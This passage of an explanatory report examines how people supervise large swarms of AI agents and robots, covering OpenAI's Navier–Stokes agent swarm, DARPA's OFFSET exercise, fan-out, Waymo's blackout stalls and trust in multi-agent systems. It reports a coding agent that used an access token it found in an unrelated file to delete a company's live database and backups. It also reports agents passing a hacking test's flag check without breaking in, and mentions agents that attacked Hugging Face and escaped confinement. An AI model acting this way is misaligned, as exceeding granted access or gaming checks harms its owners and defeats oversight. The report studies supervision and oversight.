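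Their success led staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

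*The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) describes the coordination as "a few groups, one change of direction", with Codex carrying the best ideas between groups. Mollick, who teaches management, is right that staff did very little to organise individual agents. But this summary omits several decisions that may have mattered, such as covering both possible answers, starting with an easier problem and choosing when to share findings. These decisions applied to whole groups, and the agents within each group shared ideas on their own.

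Keeping the groups apart at first probably helped. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and agents that can see one another's choices often follow the majority. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple system of agents can settle into one line of reasoning, which it calls an idea basin, and stay there. If all of OpenAI's agents had shared one message board from the start, a mistaken early hunch could have spread to every group.

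### What the staff could see

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text while working on Navier–Stokes, which would take a full-time reader more than 3,000 years to read. Most of it was probably the agents' own working rather than messages, since the total comes to about 48,000 tokens for every message sent.

OpenAI doesn't describe the screens its staff used. Its account suggests that they steered mainly by results, such as the Euler solution, and by what Codex had collected from the groups. If Codex overlooked a promising idea, the other groups might never have received it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also relied on AI summaries, and a bad one could put a false claim into the published report. In the Navier-Stokes work, a bad summary could waste time and computing power, but it couldn't affect whether a theorem was true.

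The waste could still be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million.

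### Why checking the proof was enough

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. The check works regardless of whether the person who suggested those numbers is skilled, dishonest or just lucky.

Mathematicians can check a long proof in a similar way if someone translates it into Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. OpenAI's written proof is 166 pages long, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. Nobody has to trust the AI that translated the proof, because Lean would reject a faulty step no matter who wrote it.

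Checking proofs with Lean also removes the main danger of relying on many copies of one model. Nine AI judges can all accept the same wrong answer because they share a blind spot. Lean is not a language model and did not learn from the same data, so it is no more likely to accept a mistake that convinces 10,000 copies than any other mistake. The copies' shared habits could still have kept them from finding a proof.

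People still have the essential job of making sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. If the Lean version had left out the condition that the outside force must be smooth, Lean would have accepted a proof of an easier theorem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown by 2023 that a rough force can make a version of the Euler equations break down. Checking the statement takes an expert, but it is far less work than reading the whole proof.

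A proof can be correct but hard to read. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, two mathematicians working on related problems, also had help from language models. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous" he had ever read, according to Quanta Magazine, but the pair had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August. Mathematicians can use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true, but they still have to work out why it is true before they can use the ideas in its proof elsewhere.

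### Work without such a check

Few jobs can end with a test this reliable. A company that asks 10,000 agents for a business strategy may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and even then it won't know how an alternative would have turned out. Doctors can compare an AI's diagnosis with later test results, but a patient may need treatment before those results arrive. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform but rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

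Agents can pass the checks on some tasks without doing the task. In the ExploitGym hacking test, for example, the correct flag was meant to show that an agent had broken into the program, but agents could produce it without doing so. A Lean proof doesn't have this weakness, because the proof itself is what the mathematicians asked for.

Other tasks go wrong before anyone can check the result. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes what happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in a test environment. When the agent had a problem with a login credential, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which removed the company's live database and its backups. Crane noticed soon, but 30 hours later he was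 still trying to restore customers' service.

Checking the result doesn't show how the agents behaved while producing it, either. A group of agents could write a flawless proof and also break into another company's servers. Lean can't detect that kind of danger, so even a project with a perfect final check needs some supervision while it is running. OpenAI says the mathematical work had the same safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, that it uses for all tests of its leading models.

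### Whether a researcher's private drafts helped

Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show where its ideas came from. The rumour that had prompted OpenAI's effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked on related problems for most of a year using Codex and Anthropic's Claude. On 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement, they published their own result for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

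Buckmaster had put the pair's drafts into Codex. In a statement quoted by Willison, he says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

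These statements concern two different ways the draft could have influenced the work. An agent could look it up while working on the problem, which would leave a record of the search. Or the draft could enter the training data and slightly change the model's weights, which might make the model more likely to favor a certain approach even if no agent had opened the draft. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business products by default. It adds that there is no proof the pair's work was used, and that Buckmaster doesn't claim to know whether it was.

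The known dates do not settle whether OpenAI copied the pair's work. The pair had verified their Euler proof by 22 August, and OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. OpenAI's best evidence against copying is that the proofs differ significantly. Its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge used one. This difference is less helpful as evidence for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI's proof of that result does use a smooth outside force. But both teams could have got that approach from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Quanta Magazine says they relied on heavily.

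The rumour may also have helped. Willison compares it to computer security, where hearing that a program has an undiscovered flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to find it. News that AI had solved a famous problem could justify spending millions of dollars on that problem, even if nobody knew how the solution worked.

| Question about the result | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step of the proof follow? | Lean |
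| Did the agents prove the right statement? | Mathematicians comparing the Lean version with the official problem |
| Did any agent look up private drafts? | Complete records of what the agents read |
| Did private drafts influence the model in training? | Records of the training data, and perhaps a new model trained without the drafts |
| Who supplied the decisive idea? | The prompts, the agents' working and an account of what the staff did |

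Readers can answer only the first two questions from the proof and the problem. The last would be difficult even with full access, because several people and agents may have contributed parts of the idea. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OPENAI" as its author. That byline doesn't let readers separate the contributions of earlier mathematicians, the company's staff and the agents.

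### Tools for supervising a small team

Most people who use agents run only a few and have no equivalent of Lean to check the results. They need to notice mistakes while the agents are working, and two research tools from 2025 show how an interface can help.

Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, lets a user work with a small team of agents that browse the web, write programs and handle files. A lead agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. While the agents work, the user can watch the browser, interrupt or take over. The agents must ask permission before certain actions that may be hard to reverse. The user can run several tasks at once and see which need attention.

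Microsoft's researchers tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. To save time, they used another AI to play the user. The agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. They asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, so a little human attention may improve results a lot if agents know when to ask for it. But in 18% of the tasks the agents relied on the simulated user for the final answer, so part of the gain came from what that user already knew. The simulated user also couldn't get bored or distracted, as a real person might.

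AGDebugger is a tool for developers whose AI agents have made a mistake. Before building it, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers, who had trouble finding the source of an error in a long conversation between agents. The tool shows the agents' messages and an overview of the whole conversation. A developer can go back to an earlier message, change it and rerun the agents from that point. If a planning agent misunderstood the task at message 12, the developer can correct that message and see whether the rest of the work improves.

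In a two-part study with 14 participants, the ability to go back and edit a message was especially important. It lets people test a guess about what caused a failure, which they cannot do by reading a transcript. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not test guesses this way because they could not run the internal model. Going back in a conversation also does not undo actions an agent has already taken outside it, so it would not have restored PocketOS's database.

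Neither tool was built for thousands of agents. AGDebugger's overview makes a long conversation easier to navigate, but a developer still has to decide which messages to open. With 2.7 million messages, the developer would need another program to suggest where to look.

### Approval requests and tired reviewers

If agents must ask permission before every risky step, the requests can take more time than a reviewer has. Suppose ten agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes, and a careful answer takes 30 seconds. The reviewer gets 60 requests an hour and spends half of every hour answering them. At the same rate, 10,000 agents would create 500 hours of reviewing every hour.

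People respond to frequent permission requests by reading them less carefully or turning them off. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. These users weren't necessarily careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests in a row may well approve the next one without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

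Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble. We can't conclude from this comparison that their approach is safer, because they may also give the agent longer or harder tasks.

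Interrupting an agent works only if the person notices the problem in time. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so for actions like that, a request for approval is still worth the delay. People are more likely to read these requests if they are rare. A company can also avoid some of them by not giving the agent access to anything it could seriously damage.

### How many agents a person can manage

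Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, believes that people must stay involved to keep agents' work accurate. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that people can do this only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or team could keep track of what a larger group was doing, and that large swarms should be illegal.

Programmers' experience roughly supports his number. VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise* cites the developer Addy Osmani, who tried running five to ten agents at once and found he could handle about five at most. *How Many Can You Manage*, a guide for developers, puts the limit at two or three agents if a person reviews everything they produce, but at ten or more if automatic tests do most of the checking. These are practitioners' estimates rather than experimental results,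 but they suggest that the limit depends mainly on how much of the agents' work a person has to read.

Mollick used to think that people would have to manage agents as they manage a company, by deciding who does what. He now believes that AI can learn to organise work. When he asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for an article, it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started 13 agents, and he left the rest of the organising to the AI. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) also supports his view, because agents in its simulated shared world became explorers, builders and maintainers although nobody had assigned these roles.

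But good organisation makes a large difference, and people can supply it. Lattimer and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 very hard mathematical problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. A system that the researchers designed using ideas from human management solved 78%. It explored alternatives in phases and had a team check each promising answer. The gap between 57% and 78% is only about five problems. An AI might also learn to set up such a system itself, so the result is better evidence that organisation helps than that a human must provide it.

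Agents may be able to divide a job among thousands of copies, as Mollick says, even if no person can follow what they are doing, as Davenport says. Both were true of the Navier–Stokes work. Mollick and Davenport disagree about whether someone has to follow the work, and the answer depends on whether people can check the result and prevent serious harm while the agents are working.

A legal limit of ten agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but also the Navier–Stokes proof. It would not have saved PocketOS, which lost its data to a single agent. Limiting what agents can access would fit these cases better than limiting their number, since 10,000 agents that can only write proofs may be less dangerous than one with the password to a live database. Davenport could reply that OpenAI also meant to confine the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that having so many made it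 more likely one would find a way out.

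## One operator supervising a hundred robots

Davenport would limit each person to fewer than ten AI agents, but in November 2021 single operators at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, commanded groups of around a hundred real and simulated robots. The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ground robots and drones searched mock towns for clues, enemies and a high-value target.

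Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. They belonged to one of the two teams that built systems for the program, and they measured their own commanders' workload. Their results support this conclusion as long as the robots can operate on their own and the network keeps working.

### How the commander gave orders

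The commander stood in a room without a view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment, current job and planned route. Robots with the same job had the same colour, and a synthetic voice announced failed jobs. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it not very useful outdoors, because the images were poor and robots often lost contact.

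Before a mission, the team wrote a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also issue a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let a program called the dispatcher choose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could hand over to others. One opening plan contained only eight tactics, each for several robots, so the commander did not have to direct each machine separately.

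Only the commander gave the robots orders, but many other people supported the operation by changing batteries, watching for safety problems, running the dispatcher and telling the commander which tactics to issue. The robots' task was also simpler than a real search, because they only had to recognise printed tags that stood for people, bombs and clues. Adams and colleagues expect that a commander would have more work if the robots made more recognition errors.

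### How hard the commander worked

The team recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, a program turned these measurements into a workload score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

| Period | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 measured shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
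| 16 November, after most visitors had left | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, early afternoon | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |

On 16 November, the team wanted to show its visitors as many moving robots as possible. In the first 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74 different physical robots, many of them more than once. Many got in one another's way after launch. Commanders usually gave robots time to resolve this on their own, but this one stepped in early with new orders, and the workload score reached overload within five minutes. The highest score of the exercise came shortly afterwards, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their jobs or been put out of action by mock enemies.

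The program had trouble with crowding from the start. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) explains that the launch area grew with each exercise, but the space per robot did not necessarily grow. Adding a robot can therefore make the others need more help, even if the new robot works perfectly.

The scores have important weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, so a newly trained operator might have struggled more. The headset could not track their eyes, so the team estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. Stress also seemed to raise the scores for physical effort.

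The commander on 16 November deployed 103 different vehicles, but that is the total for the whole shift, and some of them were simulated. A larger shift had 140 physical robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, treats the same exercise as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called her team's work a first step and not a final solution.

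### Failures that reached the whole group

The longest period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, before the main group of robots had taken off. The commander was trying to issue orders while the mobile network that connected the robots kept failing. After each network restart, the team also had to restart the dispatcher and every robot.

When the robots finally launched, in strong wind, drones of one older model began to fall. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, and the first attempts to recall all the drones of that model came about six minutes after the launch. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted the drones beyond a limit in their settings, after which the drones stopped correcting their balance. If so, this was a common-cause failure, because all drones with the same design and settings would have had the same weakness.

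One commander recalled another occasion when the displayed positions were half a minute or more out of date, and said, "We were flying blind." The same commander felt most overloaded when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose robots. It sometimes mixed real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could hurt someone nearby. A hundred robots were manageable as a few groups but much less so individually.

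### Fan-out

The standard estimate of how many machines one person can supervise comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

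A robot that runs unattended for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 90/10 + 1, or ten. The 1 stands for the robot the operator is helping while the other nine keep running. Each robot stops every 100 seconds, just as its turn comes round, so the operator has no time for anything else.

A high fan-out does not guarantee good work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a designer could raise its neglect time just by slowing it down. A more independent robot may also need more complicated instructions, which can cancel out the time it saves.

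People often manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could run alone and found that users left them alone for much less time. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, before it got stuck, or gave it short tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. In the example above, an operator who checks each robot after 40 seconds could supervise only five, even though the robots can run for 90 seconds.

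Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Checking takes longer with more robots, and switching between robots is harder when their situations vary more. If this raises interaction time from ten seconds to 15, fan-out falls from ten to seven.

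### When all the robots need help at once

The formula assumes that robots need help at different times. Suppose a shared fault stops all ten robots in the example at the same moment. Each robot still needs only ten seconds of attention, but the operator helps them one at a time. The first gets help immediately, the second waits ten seconds, the third waits 20, and the last waits 90, for an average wait of 45 seconds.

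If each repair lasts, the group recovers after one round, because the first robot next needs help just as the operator finishes with the tenth. A persistent fault does more damage because each robot also runs for less time before stopping again, while the operator still needs 100 seconds to attend to all ten.

| Time each robot can run unattended | Fan-out | Time each of ten robots spends waiting, per 100 seconds |
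|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 10 | 0 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 70 seconds |
| 0 seconds | 1 | 90 seconds |

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already congested.

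According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service sooner. Requiring cars to ask for confirmation was a sensible precaution when few of them needed it. Waymo had introduced the rule early on, when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages.

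Waymo (2026) reported in February that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 43 requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait 21 minutes. Outsiders cannot work out the company's real fan-out without knowing how often its assistants intervene, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies that replied to a Senate inquiry had disclosed this.

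A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that cars also blocked one another during the blackout, so waiting times alone would understate the problem. Assistants may have needed to free some cars before others, and a system that handles each car's request separately could send help to a car that others are still blocking.

Waymo's main technical remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about power outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should let them run longer without help. But a mistake in the update would reach every car, just as OpenAI's faulty update reached every copy of GPT-4o.

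### Four ways to command a group

An operator can avoid many individual requests by commanding robots as a group. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. It describes four ways a person can influence such a group. Researchers had tested most of them only in simulations or small experiments.

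The simplest way to direct many robots is to choose a plan or behaviour, such as "spread out" or "gather here", and let the robots carry it out. This was the main method in OFFSET. In an earlier experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, untrained operators did better at a foraging task when they chose behaviours than when they placed virtual beacons for the robots to react to. During the blackout, Waymo also told its whole fleet to pull over and park. It then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, which kept them from all returning to the streets at once.

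An operator can also steer one robot, or a few, and let the others follow. In a small study, groups with a human-steered robot found radiation sources significantly better than fully autonomous groups did. People generally had more control when the other robots could tell which ones were leaders. But when the robots' sensors were unreliable, leaders worked better if they looked like all the others and influenced their neighbours indirectly. The committed agents in the naming game changed a group's convention in a similar way, so a method that gives an operator influence could also help an attacker.

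The third method changes the environment the robots sense, usually by adding virtual marks to their map. Researchers have used marks modelled on ants' scent trails to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) cites research in which selecting particular robots generally worked better than placing beacons, but beacons became more useful as the group grew because they required less work from the operator. Cities now use a similar method with robotaxis. San Francisco officials expect Waymo's cars to respect geofences, virtual boundaries around emergency scenes.

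Finally, an operator can set parameters, such as how far apart robots stay or how readily they follow suggestions. Kolling and colleagues found little research on how well people do this during a mission. The task is difficult because changing a parameter affects the group only through the robots' reactions to one another, so the operator may not be able to predict the result.

Newer work keeps much of this scheme. *A review of human swarm interaction* also lists four methods, and calls for more research on trust and on controlling swarms when connections are poor. In *Human-guided Swarms* (2024), a person in virtual reality pushes a whole simulated swarm in one direction and steers it through a narrow gap. The robots still react to one another almost as before, so the operator doesn't have to guide each one around its neighbours.

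A language model can act as a go-between, as Codex did for OpenAI's staff in the Navier–Stokes work. With robots, it could turn a commander's spoken request into tactics, saving the commander from searching through menus. But if it misunderstood the request, it could send every robot the same wrong order, so the commander would need a chance to check the order first.

With any of these methods, the operator often has to divide the robots into groups. If the groups are independent, the fan-out formula applies to groups instead of individual robots. Someone who can supervise ten machines might command 100 robots in ten groups, if each group needs no more attention than one machine. Kolling and colleagues warn that this no longer works when the groups interfere with one another, as the robots did in OFFSET's crowded launch area.

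### Commands that come too early

Fan-out treats neglect as harmful, because a robot left alone eventually stops doing useful work. But a group that has just received a command may need to be left alone for a while. Researchers call this neglect benevolence, and *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines it as a benefit from waiting before giving the next command.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested the idea with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time. The operator gave the group a direction, but each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot turned towards its neighbours' average heading, until connected robots moved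 the same way.

Suppose the operator tells three robots to go north, and one sets off 30 degrees to the left of north, one due north and one 30 degrees to the right. After they average their headings, all three go north. If the operator gives a new direction before they have finished averaging, each robot makes a new error and the averaging starts again. Several commands in quick succession can therefore scatter the group, even if every command is sensible.

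The participants searched under three conditions. In two of them, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took another ten seconds to reach the screen. One of these two also had a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the group | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
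| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots stayed within range of one another. It rose with the delay, apparently because people waited to see what one command had done before they gave another. But they found fewer targets, since they were working with old information. With the predictive display, they did not find a significantly different number of targets than without a delay.

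The experiment shows that frequent commands can break up a group, but not that fewer commands always produce better results. Kolling and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that operators who gave frequent commands in a target search performed worse. They also describe a later study in which people learned, with practice, to give commands at close to the best time.

Waiting helps only if the group is likely to solve the problem on its own. The OFFSET commander could reasonably have given blocked robots more time to find new routes. During the San Francisco blackout, waiting left more cars in the way of emergency vehicles. An operator needs a way to tell these situations apart, such as a display that shows whether the number of stuck machines is rising or falling.

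### What carries over to software agents

Someone supervising software agents can also give orders to groups, let a program assign the work and restart stopped agents a few at a time. The same arithmetic applies to shared faults, but the numbers can be much larger. If an expired password stopped 10,000 agents and each needed ten seconds of attention, one person would need almost 28 hours to deal with them all.

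With copies of one model, a person may be able to avoid that queue. If all 10,000 agents have the same problem, an interface could combine their requests into one question and send the person's answer to every agent. The person would have to be sure the cases were the same, because a mistake would reach every agent too. Robots with the same software may be on different streets, and an instruction that is safe for one could be dangerous for another.

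A map is also less useful for supervising software agents. The OFFSET commanders could not see their robots directly, but they could learn much of what they needed to know from positions and routes on a map. A software agent has no position that shows whether it is testing a program or breaking into someone else's server, so its supervisor has to rely on records or summaries of its actions.

Robots give people more time to react than software agents do. The robots in the experiment on early commands moved half a metre per second, so they covered only five metres during a ten-second delay. OFFSET's drones also had to return after 10 to 20 minutes to change batteries. A software agent acts much faster and can run for as long as its owner pays for computing power, so limits on its access have to provide some of the protection that distance and batteries provide with robots.

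The number of robots is limited by what people can buy, charge and fit into a launch area, while a company can start thousands of software agents from one file. But software agents are often easier to stop safely, because a paused agent doesn't fall from the sky or block an ambulance, although anything that depends on its work may stop too.

The advice to let a group settle is the least certain to carry over from robots to AI agents. A new instruction could disrupt agents still dividing up a task, much as a new direction disrupted the robots. But the robots were settling on a direction a person had chosen. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents left to themselves can settle on an option none of them prefers. Once they have settled, changing the group's choice may take much more effort.

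## One identity in several bodies: experiments on trust

The OFFSET commanders knew how many robots they were directing, but people who use AI products often can't tell how many systems they are dealing with. One assistant may speak through a phone, a car and a kitchen speaker. A company can give five instances of one model different names and faces, and users may take them for separate advisers. These impressions affect whom people trust, whom they blame for a mistake, and how much weight they give to agreement among the systems.

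### One voice that moves between bodies

Roboticists call it re-embodiment when an identity moves from one body to another, and co-embodiment when several identities share one body. In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019) asked whether designers should keep each identity in a single body, as with people, or use these other arrangements. Participants felt comfortable with agents that moved between bodies and found the experience smoother and more efficient, but they were more concerned about situations that required expertise or concentration.

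The concern about concentration may come from experience with people, who do worse when they divide their attention. Separate instances of a model don't distract one another in this way, because each has its own working memory.

Designers can choose how many identities a machine presents, whatever software it runs. *Meet My Sidekick!* presented a robot as a single agent, as two agents that shared control of the whole body, and as two agents that controlled the head and the gripper separately. Users therefore can't determine how many independent systems there are by counting names and voices.

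### Trust in a body and trust in an identity

When people say they trust a robot, they may mean its body or the identity they recognise by its name and voice. The deconstructed trustee theory of Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) predicts that people can trust the two to different degrees. The difference in trust should depend on how the robots communicate, and it may widen after one of them does something blameworthy.

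An online experiment tested the theory by showing 210 people a short video of two Astrobees, small flying robots that NASA uses on the International Space Station. The purple robot, Bumble, flew away during a maintenance task, while the yellow robot, Honey, stayed with the viewer. The yellow robot then reported an air leak that Bumble had either caused or discovered, depending on the version. It spoke either as Honey, talking about Bumble, or in Bumble's voice, as if Bumble had temporarily taken over the yellow body. Viewers then rated how reliable and capable each body and each identity was.

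The robots' names could have affected the results, because "Honey" may suggest a warm woman and "Bumble" an incompetent man. In *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, Bejarano and Williams repeated the experiment with 189 people, calling the robots Andrew and Tyler or Sarah and Lauren. The gender of the names and voices made no meaningful difference.

In both studies, people lost more trust in the purple robot's identity than in its body when it had caused the leak. The first study found this only for ratings of capability, and the replication found it for reliability too. The replication did not reproduce other results. In the first study, people rated the yellow body as less reliable than the identity inside it, but the replication found no such difference overall.

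The replication also found that people lost trust in the yellow body when it reported damage that the purple robot had caused. Bejarano and Williams call this a tendency to "shoot the messenger". Trust in both the yellow body and its usual identity fell especially far when the purple robot's voice came from the yellow body.

The participants were reacting to a short video and did not have to rely on either robot. Bejarano and Williams also cite earlier work in which trust carried over when an identity moved to another body, and in which such a move helped preserve trust after a failure. This effect could be useful if the fault was in the first body, but it could mislead people if the fault was in software that moved with the identity.

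### Blaming every copy, or treating copies as strangers

People who judge every copy of an AI system by one copy's performance can trust the others too little or too much. Suppose a hospital has 50 tablets that run the same model, and one recommends a dangerous dose. If the cause was another patient's record pasted into that conversation, the other 49 tablets don't have the problem, and staff who stop using them lose useful help for no reason. People can also trust the other copies too much after one does well, since its questions may have been easy.

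But if the model learned the wrong dose in training, all 50 tablet computers have the same fault. A nurse who doubts the first tablet might ask a second one, get the same answer and take it as confirmation.

Staff can often tell these cases apart by asking several new instances the same question, without the first conversation's history. They need several because a single answer could be chance. If every new instance recommends the dangerous dose, the cause is probably in the weights or the system prompt. If none does, the cause was probably either something in the original conversation or chance. Only an outside source, such as a pharmacist, can show whether the dose is right.

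The people who distrusted the yellow robot may have made the first mistake, since it had only reported the leak. Their caution would make sense, though, if both robots ran the same faulty software. Their stronger reaction to the purple robot's voice is easier to justify, because the voice suggested that one system could control both bodies.

### How far several agents move opinions

A group of agents can change people's opinions more than one agent that gives the same arguments. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The prepared arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents, and when there were several, they took turns presenting them.

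Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after interacting with the agents. When the agents disagreed with them, participants who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who faced one moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one did, and three agents had a clear advantage over one on only one of the two topics.

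Participants with more agents were more likely to say they had felt pressure to agree, with 3% reporting it in the one-agent group, 12% with three agents and 20% with five. One person compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Song and colleagues suggest that five agents may have applied so much pressure that some people resisted. But participants with five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others. Younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference.

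Participants did not say that larger groups gave them better information. Song and colleagues think people may see AI agents as parts of one system and therefore treat their agreement as repetition, but did not test this explanation.

### Following a unanimous panel

People may treat agreement differently when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model put the program's reasons into words.

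Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs gave no significant improvement in accuracy over one. The way the panel split had a much larger effect on what people did:

| How the five AIs split | Switched to the majority: income | Switched to the majority: reoffending | Switched to the majority: dating |
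|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

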